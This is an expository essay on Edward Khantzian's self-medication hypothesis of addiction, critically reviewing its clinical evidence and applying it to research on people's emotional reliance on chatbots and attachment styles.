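# Khantzian's self-medication hypothesis and emotional reliance on chatbots

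## Khantzian's self-medication hypothesis

The self-medication hypothesis is a psychological theory of addiction. The American psychiatrist Edward Khantzian gave it its best-known form in *The Self-Medication Hypothesis of Addictive Disorders* (1985), an article on heroin and cocaine, and revised it over the next three decades. He held that people come to depend on drugs because the drugs relieve feelings they cannot otherwise bear, and that each person comes to prefer the drug that relieves their particular feeling. Although the theory is about drugs, its underlying subject is how people manage painful feelings, which some people now do by talking to a chatbot. Whether Khantzian's account fits those people depends in part on how well it holds for drugs.

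Khantzian (1935–2021) taught at Harvard Medical School and saw patients at the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. He helped found the American Academy of Addiction Psychiatry and later became its president. He also spent more than twenty years with Physician Health Services, a Massachusetts service for troubled doctors. Its obituary, *In Memory of Edward J. Khantzian, MD* (2021), credits him with turning attention from "pleasure seeking" to relief from suffering. His theory grew out of his clinical work, in which he asked patients what the drug did for them rather than telling them what it was doing to them, as families and doctors usually do.

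### The explanations he rejected

Popular accounts in the early 1970s attributed addiction to peer pressure, escape, euphoria and self-destruction. Early psychoanalysts had a more elaborate version of the pleasure theory, in which drives seek satisfaction and the drug is a source of gratification or a symbol of something else. Khantzian and the psychologist Catherine Treece reviewed that literature for *Psychodynamics of Drug Dependence* (1977), a US government monograph edited by Blaine and Julius. They criticized the early analysts for failing to distinguish between classes of drugs. If what matters is the meaning of taking something in, it makes little difference whether the drug is heroin or amphetamine.

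Khantzian's main argument against pleasure as the cause of addiction was that most people who use addictive drugs don't become addicted. In Psychiatric Times' *The Theory of Self-Medication and Addiction*, a late summary of his views, he put the share who do at only 10 to 20 percent. Nearly everyone who takes the drug feels its pleasant effects, so they cannot explain why a minority becomes addicted. Khantzian (2012), in *Reflections on Treating Addictive Disorders*, added that in almost half a century of practice he had not met a patient who became or stayed addicted for the pleasure of it, or who had started using drugs in order to die. When he did see suicidal behaviour, he thought years of drug use were more likely to have caused it.

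The argument from numbers shows that something about the person matters, but not that it is pain. An inherited sensitivity to the drug or an unusually strong pleasure response would also single out a minority. Khantzian accepted that genes matter but thought they were not enough on their own.

Khantzian's account of pleasure also poses a problem. In an interview, TherapyRoute's *Modifying the Medication*, he proposed that people prone to addiction live with a vague, joyless misery, and that when a drug relieves it they mistake the relief for a "high". He may well be right, but if reported euphoria is treated as disguised relief, no patient's report of euphoria can count as evidence against the theory. Testing it then requires evidence other than what patients say they felt.

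### What he took from other analysts

The idea predates Khantzian, as he acknowledged. In the 1950s and 1960s, Gerard, Kornetsky and Chein studied young heroin users in inner-city New York rather than in the analyst's office. They saw the drug as a way for these teenagers to cope with overwhelming anxiety about adult life, for which they had little preparation and few role models. In Khantzian's view, the researchers did not consider that opiates might have a specific effect. They described a general tranquillising effect and, having studied only opiate users, could not compare them with users of other drugs.

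In 1969, Wieder and Kaplan described the drug of choice, the substance a person returns to after trying several, as a "corrective" or "prosthesis", an artificial part that does a job the person's own mind is failing to do. In their account, users sought relief from distress that they could not achieve on their own, and people with different personalities chose different drugs. A year later, Krystal and Raskin reported that many of their patients could not tell anxiety from depression or put either into words, and experienced both as something wrong in the body. It is hard to think through a feeling, or to tell a friend about it, without knowing what it is.

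The closest forerunner of the hypothesis is Wurmser's *Psychoanalytic Considerations of the Etiology of Compulsive Drug Use* (1974). Wurmser called all compulsive drug use "an attempt at self-treatment" and wrote that patients prefer the drugs that help with the emotions that trouble them most. He had provided intensive psychotherapy to 19 patients on methadone, a long-acting opiate that clinics give in place of heroin, and had treated 14 of them for months or years. All of them described loneliness, emptiness and depression before they used drugs and again after withdrawal. Therapy brought out intense rage, shame or hurt in every one, and methadone reduced those feelings, though several patients felt bored instead.

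Wurmser also reported that patients who lost their supply of narcotics typically turned to alcohol and sedatives, which belong to a different pharmacological class. He took this as proof that the need was emotional and not physical. It equally suggests that people will accept another drug when their preferred one is unavailable, which fits poorly with the idea of a close match between drug and feeling.

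### Two claims

Khantzian's hypothesis combines two separate claims, which *Further evidence of self-medication* (McKernan, Nash and colleagues, 2015) presents as he stated them in 2003. The first is that drugs become addicting because they can relieve, remove or change psychological suffering. The second is that there is "a considerable degree of specificity" in which drug a person chooses, because drugs differ in their psychological and physiological effects. The first claim could be true and the second false, because unhappy people might take whatever is cheap and near. Evidence that unhappy people use more drugs therefore does not by itself show whether angry people prefer heroin.

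The pairings below come from Khantzian's articles of 1985 and 2012.

| Class of drug | Painful state | What the drug does for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Opiates, such as heroin | Rage, aggression, agitation | Calms and contains the anger |
| Stimulants, such as cocaine and amphetamines | Depletion, boredom and low self-worth; in other people, restlessness and hyperactivity | Gives energy and confidence; settles and focuses some restless people |
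| Depressants, such as alcohol and sedatives | Constriction: feelings out of reach, closeness to others too threatening | Releases feeling and loosens the defences against contact (hence Khantzian's phrase "ego solvent"); heavier doses calm rage |

The pairings between feelings and drugs are looser than they look in a table. In Khantzian's account, people use both heavy drinking and heroin to manage rage. Stimulants appeal to people with too little energy, people with too much, and expansive, self-sufficient people who take cocaine to heighten those traits. Almost any patient can be made to fit this scheme after the fact, so a fair test of specificity has to state the expected pairing before checking which drug the patient uses.

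### How a person arrives at a drug of choice

The process starts well before any drug use. Khantzian thought that people learn to manage their feelings largely from those who look after them, and that neglect or trauma can leave an adult without this skill. Such a person tends to feel either too much, overwhelmed by anger or dread, or too little, aware only of a discomfort they can't name. They then try drugs, usually several, for ordinary reasons. Wurmser mentioned curiosity and the wish not to be the only teenager in the group who has never tried them.

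Most people who experiment with drugs go no further. But if one of the drugs happens to relieve someone's painful state, that person experiences it differently from other people, returns to it, and comes to prefer it over the others. Khantzian held that long use erodes the person's other ways of coping and prevents new ones from developing.

Khantzian's early work in a methadone programme led him to an explanation of why fear of the consequences often does not stop people from self-medicating. The idea of injecting himself with street drugs repelled him. He tactfully told his patients so and asked how they had felt about doing it. They repeatedly reported little or no alarm. He noticed the same lack of worry in patients who had stopped using drugs but let their licences lapse, left insurance premiums unpaid and had preventable dental problems. He concluded that a weak capacity for self-care,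 combined with emotional pain, makes addiction likely.

In Khantzian's hypothesis, people come upon their drug rather than working out what is wrong and picking a remedy, as the word "medication" might suggest. According to Wurmser, they often find it only "after long shopping around". Many of Khantzian's opiate patients had discovered the drug's calming effect after another drug made them worse. Sedatives, alcohol, cocaine or amphetamines had brought out violent and sometimes murderous feelings, which an opiate then quieted.

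Khantzian describes a 29-year-old former prisoner who entered a closed psychiatric ward because he was losing control of his drinking and cocaine use. The man became agitated and intimidating when he saw staff put a disturbed patient in restraints, which reminded him of attacks by prison guards. When Khantzian came to see him, he apologised and explained that alcohol and cocaine were setting off verbal outbursts he could control less and less. He had a history of knife fights and had begun taking opiates more often to subdue his violence. He liked opiates so much more than other drugs that he knew he had to stay away from them, having watched too many people become hopelessly dependent or die. Classifying him by the alcohol and cocaine use that led to his admission would have missed his preference for opiates.

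Khantzian thought the pattern also occurred in people whose lives were not violent. A successful 35-year-old physician, the son of a wealthy and cruel father, became dependent on opiates as his relationships failed and his severely ill patients wore him down. Above all, he noticed that the drugs calmed his bitterness and mounting rage. They also helped him stay energetic at work, which is surprising for sedating drugs.

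Two of Khantzian's patients described opposite effects from cocaine. A 30-year-old man who had felt awkward and unattractive since adolescence said that it gave him power, let him talk and, above all, stopped him worrying about what people thought of him. Cocaine calmed the other patient, a hyperactive, expansive 40-year-old accountant. Acting out his morning for Khantzian, he mimed snorting several lines, breathed a sigh of relaxation, and described how he could then sit still and work through his backlog of papers. This changed Khantzian's mind, as he had assumed that the accountant took cocaine to become more hyperactive and expansive. He came to suspect that the accountant and patients like him were unknowingly treating an attention deficit or a mood disorder. Khantzian gave several cocaine patients methylphenidate, a longer-acting stimulant prescribed for attention disorders, and reported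 that it steadied them.

The accountant is the most persuasive case in the 1985 article because a stimulant calmed him, which its reputation would not have led him to expect. His case also shows how loose the theory was. Khantzian began the consultation with one self-medication explanation and ended it with another, and either would have counted in the theory's favour. The methylphenidate results are better evidence because they come from an intervention, but Khantzian treated only a handful of people, had no comparison group, and judged the results himself.

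### The evidence in 1985

Khantzian based his account of opiates mainly on his observations of more than 200 addicts. Their histories showed lifelong trouble with rage and violence that began before the addiction, often in families where they had been both victims and perpetrators of abuse. They told him that opiates made them feel normal, calm and mellow. In group treatment he watched restless, abusive patients settle as they stabilised on methadone. His experience was extensive, but these were still the observations of a single clinician. He relied on patients' memories for the order of events, saw only people who had come to a clinician's notice, and had no comparison group of equally angry people who had never used heroin.

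He also drew on a more systematic study, in which he and Treece interviewed 133 narcotic addicts from a methadone programme, a residential setting and the street. They diagnosed them by the criteria of DSM-III, the American Psychiatric Association's manual at the time. More than 60 percent had depression and more than 65 percent had a personality disorder. Because the sample included people from the street, these high rates are harder to explain by who seeks treatment. But the study bears on the relief claim far more than on specificity, because Khantzian's theory of heroin is about rage, which neither diagnosis measures. A diagnosis made during an addiction also does not show which came first.

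*Psychopathology in opioid addicts* (1986) reported on 533 addicts seeking treatment, 74 percent of whom had had a mood disorder at some point in their lives. Their depression generally lifted within six months without specific treatment, and only 2 percent were depressed both on arrival and at the six-month follow-up. If most had been medicating a long-standing depression, far more should still have been depressed at follow-up. The pattern looks more like a response to crisis, since people tend to seek treatment when things are at their worst. These results weaken the idea that a stable illness underlies the addiction, but not the claim that people use drugs for relief, because even passing misery can drive someone to a drug while it lasts.

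The treatment trials that Khantzian cited in support also gave conflicting results. In a trial with 72 narcotic addicts, psychotherapy made no appreciable difference. In another, with 110, patients who received psychotherapy improved more and needed less methadone than those who had only drug counselling. There was even less evidence on cocaine, and Khantzian acknowledged that no study of a large, representative sample existed. He described the results overall as inconsistent or inconclusive but suggestive, which seems fair.

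### From diagnoses to distress

The 1985 article tied addiction to "painful affect states and related psychiatric disorders". In *The self-medication hypothesis of substance use disorders* (1997), Khantzian acknowledged that diagnostic studies had given the theory mixed support. He argued that studies of painful feelings and subjective distress supported it more consistently, so he shifted the theory's emphasis to suffering, whether or not a person had a psychiatric disorder. He extended the account to nicotine, and to people who had schizophrenia or post-traumatic stress disorder along with an addiction. He also paid more attention to patients who seem to feel nothing at all, for whom a drug may make emotions accessible.

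Khantzian later insisted that critics had also misread the older version of his hypothesis. A respected colleague liked to say that alcohol causes depression but depression does not cause alcoholism. "I never said depression causes alcoholism," Khantzian replied in the TherapyRoute interview. His claim was about suffering, whether or not the person had a diagnosis. DuPont and Gold went much further than the colleague in 2007, calling the hypothesis "dangerously false and misleading".

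The suffering now had a source as well. From 1997 on, Khantzian placed self-medication within a wider difficulty with self-regulation, and by 2012 he was calling addiction "fundamentally a disorder of self-regulation". He named four areas in which his patients had trouble:

- recognising and managing feelings;
- keeping a steady sense of self and of self-esteem;
- forming relationships that give comfort;
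- controlling behaviour, above all in looking after their own safety and health.

Problems in one area worsen the others. Someone who cannot admit to needing people will be lonely, and someone who cannot identify loneliness will not think to do anything about it. Khantzian found that his patients often acted as though they needed nobody, and suffered for it. They were seldom the clinging, dependent characters described in older theory. He wrote that drugs "help" in each area, using quotation marks because the help is short-lived. Over time, people come to use the drug for its own sake, and it weakens the capacities it had substituted for.

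This version is more humane than the one from 1985 and probably closer to the truth, since many people with addictions fit no other diagnosis. It is also harder to disprove, because researchers can count diagnoses, but distress is a matter of degree and nearly everyone has some. A theory that covers both people who feel too much and people who feel too little needs specificity, or something equally definite, to keep it from covering everybody. However, little in the four areas is unique to drugs. Anything that quickly changes how a person feels, or that gives comfort without the risks of other people, could in principle serve the same purpose.

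### Chatbots and emotional use

Modern chatbots run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce fluent replies to users' messages. General-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, answer questions, write code and draft letters, but will also discuss personal problems such as a divorce at any hour. Companion chatbots, such as Replika, play a friend, partner or fictional character, and their makers design them for an ongoing relationship. Emotional use, which need not be harmful, means turning to either kind of chatbot to manage feelings or for company. Emotional reliance begins when such use becomes a person's regular or main way of coping, which roughly corresponds to the last step of Khantzian's sequence.

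Most research has dealt with dedicated companion chatbots. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (Huang, Stodolska and Sultana, 2026) also examined general-purpose models, using discussions on Reddit. People described using them to work through emotions, rehearse difficult conversations, and think about faith and the meaning of life, and some wanted companionship. They were fairly consistent in saying that they turned to chatbots because they are always available, are anonymous, do not seem to judge, and leave users owing nothing to anybody. The chatbots offered validation, questions that prompted reflection, and company. The discussions also included worries about dependence and unreliable mental health advice.

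Two of those reasons, the absence of judgment and of obligation, recall Khantzian's patients, who wanted comfort but dared not ask for it. The resemblance is only suggestive, because people who can easily ask for comfort also like a listener who is available at any hour and to whom they owe no favours. Forum posts also cannot show how common emotional use is, let alone reliance. Huang and colleagues did not set out to generalise, and they caution that people who post on Reddit may not be representative of other users.

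## Alcohol as an "ego solvent" and the chatbot as a confidant

Khantzian's account of alcohol is more relevant to chatbots than his accounts of heroin and cocaine, because it is about closeness to other people. It depends on two psychoanalytic terms. The superego is roughly the conscience, and the source of guilt. The ego deals with the outside world and also keeps unwelcome feelings out of awareness through defences, such as denying that one wants anything from anybody. An old joke, usually credited to the psychoanalyst Otto Fenichel, is that the superego is the part of the mind that dissolves in alcohol. On that view, people drink to get rid of guilt.

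Khantzian didn't dispute this, but he thought alcohol was "at least as good an ego solvent". In his version, it dissolves the defences that keep other people at a distance. An ego solvent would appeal to someone who would like comfort and cannot ask for it, whereas a superego solvent would appeal to someone who feels guilty. In *Some Treatment Implications of the Ego and Self Disturbances in Alcoholism*, Khantzian (1981) had already granted that alcoholics try to drown their guilt, but he thought they suffered more from never having come to regard themselves as good enough.

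Khantzian used the term "counter-dependent" for patients who wanted comfort but acted as though they needed nobody. One patient used the phrase "born isolationist". In some patients he saw a pose of self-sufficiency and disdain for needing anyone. Others were too drained by depression to seek contact, and he thought stimulants did more for them than alcohol.

According to the 1981 chapter, drinkers of this kind wall off their affectionate feelings along with their angry ones, and alcohol lets them feel and express both. Khantzian also drew on the analyst Henry Krystal, who thought alcoholics liked the drug partly because it wears off, which let them express such feelings briefly and therefore "safely". For example, a man can tell his brother he loves him while drunk and be his usual self the next morning. If Krystal was right, the defences return when the drinker sobers up, and he needs another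 drink to get past them again.

The effect depends on the dose. Low to moderate amounts loosen the defences of a constricted person. Heavier drinking calms rage and agitation, and very heavy drinking obliterates feeling, including any wish for company. So the phrase "ego solvent" describes the effect of the first few drinks, whereas most alcoholics see a doctor because of heavier drinking. One of Khantzian's patients in 1981, a 51-year-old tradesman, had for decades drunk large amounts with his workmates in a pub where people of his own nationality gathered. He was a leader among them and, by his own account and his wife's, never drunk. Then his shoe shop closed. By the time he came for treatment, he needed alcohol to start and finish the day, and he had the shakes every morning. Khantzian used the case to make a point about regaining control, but it also shows that a person's later drinking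 can have little in common with their earlier drinking.

Khantzian's emphasis changed over the years. In 1981 he called alcoholics "desperately dependent people" and described two extremes, those who leaned on others for reassurance and approval and those who defensively denied needing any. By 2012 he was saying addicted people were more often counter-dependent than clinging. The difference affects what his theory predicts about chatbots, since people who crave reassurance and people who refuse it would probably use them differently.

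### Alcohol among strangers

If alcohol softens people's defences, a moderate dose should make strangers warmer towards each other. *Alcohol Makes Smiles More “Contagious,” but Only for Men*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes the best-known test, an experiment by Michael Sayette, Catharine Fairbairn and colleagues. The researchers put 720 healthy social drinkers, aged 21 to 28, into groups of three. Each group received vodka with cranberry juice, a non-alcoholic drink, or a placebo, which was a non-alcoholic drink that passed for an alcoholic one. The placebo matters because people may relax just from thinking they are drinking alcohol.

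Sayette and colleagues published their first results in 2012. They had filmed groups of three strangers drinking and talking. Alcohol increased the outward signs of good feeling, reduced the signs of bad feeling, and raised people's ratings of how well their group had bonded. A later analysis measured how readily one person's genuine smile set off another's. Coders can tell genuine smiles from polite ones by a standard procedure, which makes this measure harder to fake than a questionnaire. Alcohol made the smiles more infectious, but only among men.

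This experiment is good evidence that alcohol eases first contact, but weaker evidence that it acts as an ego solvent, because the participants were ordinary social drinkers. Khantzian's idea implies that people with the strongest defences should benefit most, and the experiment did not group participants by how guarded they were. The result for men might fit if young men are more guarded with strangers than young women are, but that is a guess made after seeing the data.

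*Alcohol does not influence trust in others or oxytocin* (Wenger, Hamm and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious difficulty. The trial compared the same people with and without alcohol, so differences between groups of drinkers cannot explain its results. Alcohol improved mood and increased risk-taking, but it did not change how much participants trusted others or their levels of oxytocin, a hormone that many researchers link to bonding. If alcohol had dissolved their defences against depending on people, they ought to have trusted others more. Better mood and greater risk-taking would be enough to explain a lively evening among strangers, without any change in those defences.

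In *Functional Benefits of (Modest) Alcohol Consumption*, Dunbar, Launay and colleagues (2016) combined a national survey with observational studies and found that social drinkers had more friends they could depend on for support and trusted their local community more. They suggest that drinking together works through the brain's endorphins, as laughing, singing and dancing do. But the causation could easily run the other way, since people with many friends get more invitations to drink.

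Some of alcohol's effects may have little to do with its chemistry. *Alcohol and social connectedness for new residential university students* reports that new students felt less nervous about meeting people when they had a drink, but also that they used drinking as a pretext. One student felt odd knocking on a neighbour's door in the afternoon to offer a cup of tea, but not when offering a drink. Another said that drinking "gives you an excuse just to sit around and talk". For a counter-dependent person, the excuse could matter as much as the alcohol, because it lets them have company without admitting that they wanted it.

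### Disclosure to a machine

A chatbot offers a pretext too. People open ChatGPT to fix a paragraph or plan a week, and can drift into talking about what is bothering them. More importantly, like drinkers, they then say things they would otherwise keep to themselves.

*It's Only a Computer*, the classic 2014 experiment by Gale Lucas and colleagues, predates modern chatbots. Participants answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. The researchers told some of them that the interviewer was automated and others that a person was operating it. Believing that the interviewer was automated led participants to report less fear of disclosing, try less hard to make a good impression, and show sadness more openly. However, the experiment compared a computer with a stranger, while most people's alternative to a chatbot is confiding in a friend or partner, or telling no one.

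Recent work fits this result, although it relies on self-reports. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) summarises research in which a companion chatbot's affirming replies and apparent lack of judgement encourage users to disclose more, which then strengthens the relationship and their reliance on the chatbot. Lucas's experiment did not isolate the effect of affirming replies. People might open up to a present-day chatbot because nobody is judging them or because its replies are so agreeable, and it is difficult to separate the two.

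Researchers who study social anxiety, the fear of being badly thought of, give a similar explanation. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* describes socially anxious people as threatened by face-to-face conversation and drawn to channels they can control. A chatbot is available on demand, does not directly judge them, and lets them set the pace. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, cites a 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers for Common Sense Media in which a third had at least once chosen a chatbot over a person when something important was at stake.

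"Solvent" is probably the wrong word for a chatbot. Alcohol lowers the drinker's defences against other people, but a user can confide in a chatbot with those defences intact, because no one is there who could reject them or think less of them. Lin and Hou (2026) interviewed seven undergraduates about ChatGPT for *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*. They describe it as a shield against vulnerability, and the students' remarks support this. One said of a romantic partner, "I would tell ChatGPT things I would never tell him". Another valued not having to worry about hurting ChatGPT's feelings.

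### Who confides in chatbots

If chatbots suit people who cannot admit to needing others, those people should confide in chatbots the most. Psychologists can test something close to this with attachment theory, which was first applied to infants and their carers. In adults' close relationships, they measure two tendencies. Attachment anxiety is a fear of being abandoned and a strong need for reassurance. Attachment avoidance is discomfort with closeness and a preference for relying on oneself. People who score low on both are "securely attached". Avoidance seems much like counter-dependence, so on Khantzian's account, avoidance rather than anxiety should predict confiding in a chatbot.

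Lin and Hou's interviews seem to support this. The three students who described themselves as avoidant used ChatGPT so they wouldn't have to open up to a partner. One said it might be "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being". The three secure students used it to sort out their thoughts, and one of them said it would not replace talking to her partner. The seventh student described a mixture of the two styles. But seven people is a tiny sample, and none of them was anxiously attached. The students also chose their own labels after an interviewer had explained the theory to them, so those who called themselves avoidant may well have described their use of ChatGPT to match.

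Larger studies mostly point to anxiety instead. *Do Attachment Styles Shape ChatGPT Usage?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 168 frequent users aged 18 to 25. It measured anxiety with statements such as "I need a lot of reassurance that I am loved by my partner", and avoidance with statements such as "I try to avoid getting too close to my partner". More anxious users were more emotionally engaged, which meant finding it easier to share struggles with ChatGPT than with people, feeling relief afterwards and feeling understood. They also trusted ChatGPT more and were more likely to act on its suggestions. Their messages contained more emotional words and more references to themselves, even though much of the use was for things like homework.

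Avoidant users trusted ChatGPT less, but this is weak evidence against the prediction. The survey measured trust with one statement, about whether ChatGPT gives accurate information, and a person can doubt a chatbot's accuracy and still confide in it. The study reported no link between avoidance and emotional engagement, which is stronger evidence against the prediction. But everyone in the sample already used ChatGPT often, so the study cannot show who starts using it.

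*Trust, Anxious Attachment, and Conversational AI Adoption Intentions in Digital Counseling* reports a survey of 239 American adults who had not yet tried chatbot counselling. Those higher in attachment anxiety were more willing to use it, while attachment avoidance had no clear association with willingness. However, the paper also cites earlier work by Gillath and colleagues, who found that anxiously attached people trusted AI less, and that making people feel less secure lowered their trust. Gillath's team asked about AI in general, though, and people may distrust AI as a whole while liking the chatbot they use every day.

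Anxiety may matter more for how people compare chatbots with humans than for how much they use them. *Youth and emotional vulnerability predict chatbot appeal* found that anxiety was unrelated to how often people used chatbots or how comforting they found them, but anxious people found chatbots easier to deal with than humans. Anxious people also seem to run a greater risk of problematic dependence. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that the more an AI companion met users' psychological needs, the more problematic their dependence tended to be, and that this association was stronger in anxious users.

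A broader survey, *Attached to the Algorithm* (Zapf, Yankouskaya and colleagues, 2026), does support part of Khantzian's prediction. It questioned 515 university staff and students who had used a large language model, and separated reliance for tasks and decisions from reliance on the model as a companion. Reliance for tasks was highest in avoidant people. This makes sense if they find it hard to ask others for help. Wang and colleagues note that avoidant employees seek less help at work, and a chatbot lets them get help without owing a colleague anything. They may use it to avoid depending on people without ever confiding in it.

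Companion-like reliance was highest in people who scored high on both anxiety and avoidance. They are arguably a better match for Khantzian's patients than purely avoidant people are. His patients yearned for contact but dared not seek it, and a high avoidance score alone does not show whether someone yearns for contact or is content without it. One item on the questionnaire that Wang and colleagues used, "I want to get close to my partner, but I keep pulling back," closely resembles his description. It counts towards avoidance, but someone who agrees with it is also admitting to a wish for closeness.

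Zapf and colleagues also found that people who talked with God several times a day relied less on language models for confidence, support and decisions, and were less likely to treat them as companions. Prayer, like a chatbot, is available at any hour and carries no risk of gossip. People who already have such a confidant may feel less need for another, but religious people may also have more company or be warier of the technology.

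Nearly all of these studies rely on self-report, and counter-dependent people, by definition, have trouble admitting what they need. Lin and Hou cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which 92.9 percent of users showed companionship-style behaviour in their conversation logs, but only 11.8 percent said they used AI for companionship. If avoidant people under-report more than anxious people do, surveys would make anxiety look more important than it is. Nearly all of the studies also measured people at only one point in time, and *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings* points out that insecure attachment may come before heavy chatbot use, develop alongside it, or share a cause with it.

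On the present evidence, the people who confide in chatbots are probably those who badly want reassurance, especially if they also shrink from asking for it, rather than avoidant people, as a simple prediction would have it. Khantzian's 1981 chapter could account for this because it covers people who crave approval as well as people who deny needing any. But it could account for the opposite result too, so neither result would support it much.

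### Towards people or around them

The drinking companion and the chatbot differ most in who hears what the person says. A man who becomes talkative after two beers is usually talking to somebody. That person may answer badly or may have felt the same way for years, but either way now knows something about him. When he types the same thing to a chatbot, it may never reach another person. Lin and Hou's student, for example, could tell ChatGPT something and keep it from a partner.

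Alcohol can also isolate people. Many drink alone, and heavy doses cut people off from whoever is in the room. Another of Khantzian's patients from 1981, also 51, had grown up with an alcoholic mother and a depressed father, and could hardly talk about feelings. When his 11-year-old son fell seriously ill, he turned increasingly to alcohol and drugs and became more withdrawn, so even if drinking loosened his defences, it did not bring him closer to anyone.

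Other people's reactions reached him a little. He told his therapy group, without visible emotion, about behaviour at work that could have harmed him and others, and a group member exclaimed at how vulnerable he had left himself. Later he asked Khantzian why he had been gruff in a recent session. Khantzian admitted that he got that way when worried, and said he had been doing the worrying that the patient was not doing for himself. This exchange depended on the patient noticing an unwelcome reaction and asking about it. People who go to a chatbot because it won't react badly will have fewer such exchanges.

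Still, the chatbot might lead people towards others more slowly. Someone who has never put a feeling into words could first tell a chatbot, where nothing is at risk, and then find it easier to tell a friend. Lin and Hou suggest that therapists could use chatbots this way with avoidant clients, though they did not test it. De Freitas reviews what evidence there is. In the survey of teenagers, 18 percent had used AI companions to practise social interaction. In a six-week study, students who used a wellness chatbot came to feel more connected to their university than those who did not. In another study, people who saw their companion as more humanlike reported larger effects on their dealings with other humans.

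None of this evidence quite addresses the question. Teenagers who say they are practising may never use what they practise, and feeling connected to a university is very different from telling someone you are frightened. The evidence for the opposite worry, that chatbots replace human company or weaken social skills, is no firmer. De Freitas identifies a four-week randomised trial and a year-long panel study as the strongest evidence for this worry, but notes that neither compared chatbot users with people who used no AI. He says rigorous research on substitution is urgently needed.

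The answer may also depend on which chatbot people use and whom else they have. In surveys that De Freitas describes, users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their chatbot than to anyone except a family member, while ChatGPT users ranked theirs below every human relationship. Lin and Hou's secure students seem to have been rehearsing, since they already talked to their partners and used ChatGPT to get their thoughts in order first. The student with the crutch is a harder case, because that student has a partner to talk to and prefers not to. To find out whether practice helps someone like that, researchers would have to ask the partner some months later whether the student was telling them more.

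## Does the choice of drug follow the feeling it relieves?

The second half of Khantzian's hypothesis, specificity, is that the kind of distress a person feels predicts the kind of drug they use. Testing it requires at least two feelings and at least two drugs. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for 200 people in treatment for addiction, half troubled mainly by anger and half mainly by depression.

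| Illustration (invented numbers) | Prefer heroin | Prefer cocaine |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly angry | 70 | 30 |
| Mainly depressed | 30 | 70 |

A nurse in this imaginary clinic who knew only what a patient felt could guess the drug correctly seven times in ten. But if patients chose heroin more often only because it was cheaper than cocaine in the neighbourhood, both rows might show 70 for heroin and 30 for cocaine. The patients would be just as unhappy and dependent, but knowing their feelings would not help the nurse guess the drug. A study of heroin users alone, such as Khantzian and Treece's interviews, fills in only the heroin column, so it cannot show which of the two situations holds.

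Khantzian explained such a pattern as the result of people seeking relief, but the table could look the same if he were wrong. Years of heroin use might make people angry, or angry people might have friends who use heroin. Showing that feelings predict which drugs people use is therefore not enough to confirm his explanation, but most researchers have tried to show only that.

### Heroin users and amphetamine users

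Khantzian's 1985 article drew on a comparison Harvey Milkman and William Frosch published in 1973. Milkman gave a fuller account in his 1974 dissertation, *Quantitative Analysis and Clinical Impressions of Ego Functioning in Preferential Abusers*. The participants were ten men who preferred heroin, ten who preferred amphetamine, and ten others for comparison. All were white, middle-class New Yorkers aged 21 to 30. Milkman accepted amphetamine users only if they had tried opiates and disliked them, so that their social circle alone could not explain their choice.

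Each drug user gave two interviews, one sober and one after a dose of his preferred drug, with morphine used in place of heroin. The interviewer did not know which drug a man used or whether he had just taken it. Raters, who did not know either, then scored edited tapes of the interviews on "ego functions" such as judgement, impulse control and relations with other people.

The heroin users scored worse than the amphetamine users on most of these functions and showed stronger aggression. Milkman's impression was that the men who used heroin held themselves in contempt and withdrew from other people, while those who used amphetamines had an inflated sense of their own worth and sought confrontation. When the interviewer asked what made them angry, one heroin user said being criticised and an amphetamine user said apathy.

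Khantzian took this as support, and the heroin users' aggression does fit his pairing of opiates with rage. The amphetamine users fit less well. Milkman and Frosch thought amphetamine bolstered the way these men already dealt with the world. The drug would then suit their personality, but it wouldn't obviously relieve anything unless their inflated self-regard covered up a feeling of worthlessness, and Milkman did assume something like this. When sober, though, the amphetamine users did not differ significantly from the comparison group, which weakens the idea that they were making up for a deficit (with ten men in each group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected).

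The interviews under the influence are more of a problem for Khantzian. If opiates restrain rage, the heroin users should have controlled their impulses better after the morphine. But both groups had worse control on their drug than off it, and the heroin users' aggression did not fall significantly. The doses may explain this. Milkman gave 15 milligrams of morphine to men whose usual dose of heroin was several times larger, and some of them may hardly have noticed it. So the experiment neither supports nor refutes the claim about rage.

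Another possible explanation for the differences between the groups is that the heroin users were more disturbed, rather than disturbed in a different way, since they were worse off on nearly everything. Milkman had predicted that the amphetamine users would have poorer impulse control, but found the reverse. Earlier, counsellors at a Californian rehabilitation centre had described amphetamine users as more open and insightful than heroin users, whereas a study at the federal hospital in Lexington had found amphetamine users more withdrawn and antisocial. Milkman pointed out that the two institutions admitted different sorts of patient. Where researchers recruit heroin users may therefore affect the findings as much as the drug does.

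### Larger groups of patients

In 1992, Weiss, Griffin and Mirin reported on 494 hospital inpatients with drug problems. Most had used drugs in response to depressive symptoms, whatever their drug of choice. This gives some support to the idea that people use drugs for relief. But it is close to the opposite of what Khantzian needed to show that people choose particular drugs for particular feelings, because depression should then have been more prominent among users of some drugs than of others.

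However, these were the patients' own explanations. *The wrath of grapes versus the self-medication hypothesis* (1997), a commentary on Khantzian's 1997 article, warned clinicians to watch for rationalisation and distorted memory when patients explain their drug use. Most people would accept "I was depressed" as a reason for taking any drug, so patients may have given it even when it wasn't the main one. That could hide real differences between drugs and inflate the evidence that people take them for relief.

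McKernan and colleagues tried to do better by measuring personality rather than asking for reasons. They studied 304 people in treatment, and two raters independently used medical records to classify each as dependent on a depressant, an opiate or a stimulant. The researchers wrote down beforehand what they expected of each group:

- Depressant users would hold back their emotions and over-control their anger, to avoid acknowledging that they were depressed.
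- Opiate users would be more aggressive, hostile, depressed and traumatised, with weaker control over their behaviour.
- Stimulant users would be joyless, suspicious and prone to mania, and would hold their emotions back less.

The groups differed significantly on the measures chosen for depressant users and for opiate users, but not on those chosen for stimulant users. The researchers committed to these pairings of drug and measure in advance, which removes the main weakness of Khantzian's case histories. This is probably the best evidence from people already in treatment that the choice of drug follows the feeling it relieves.

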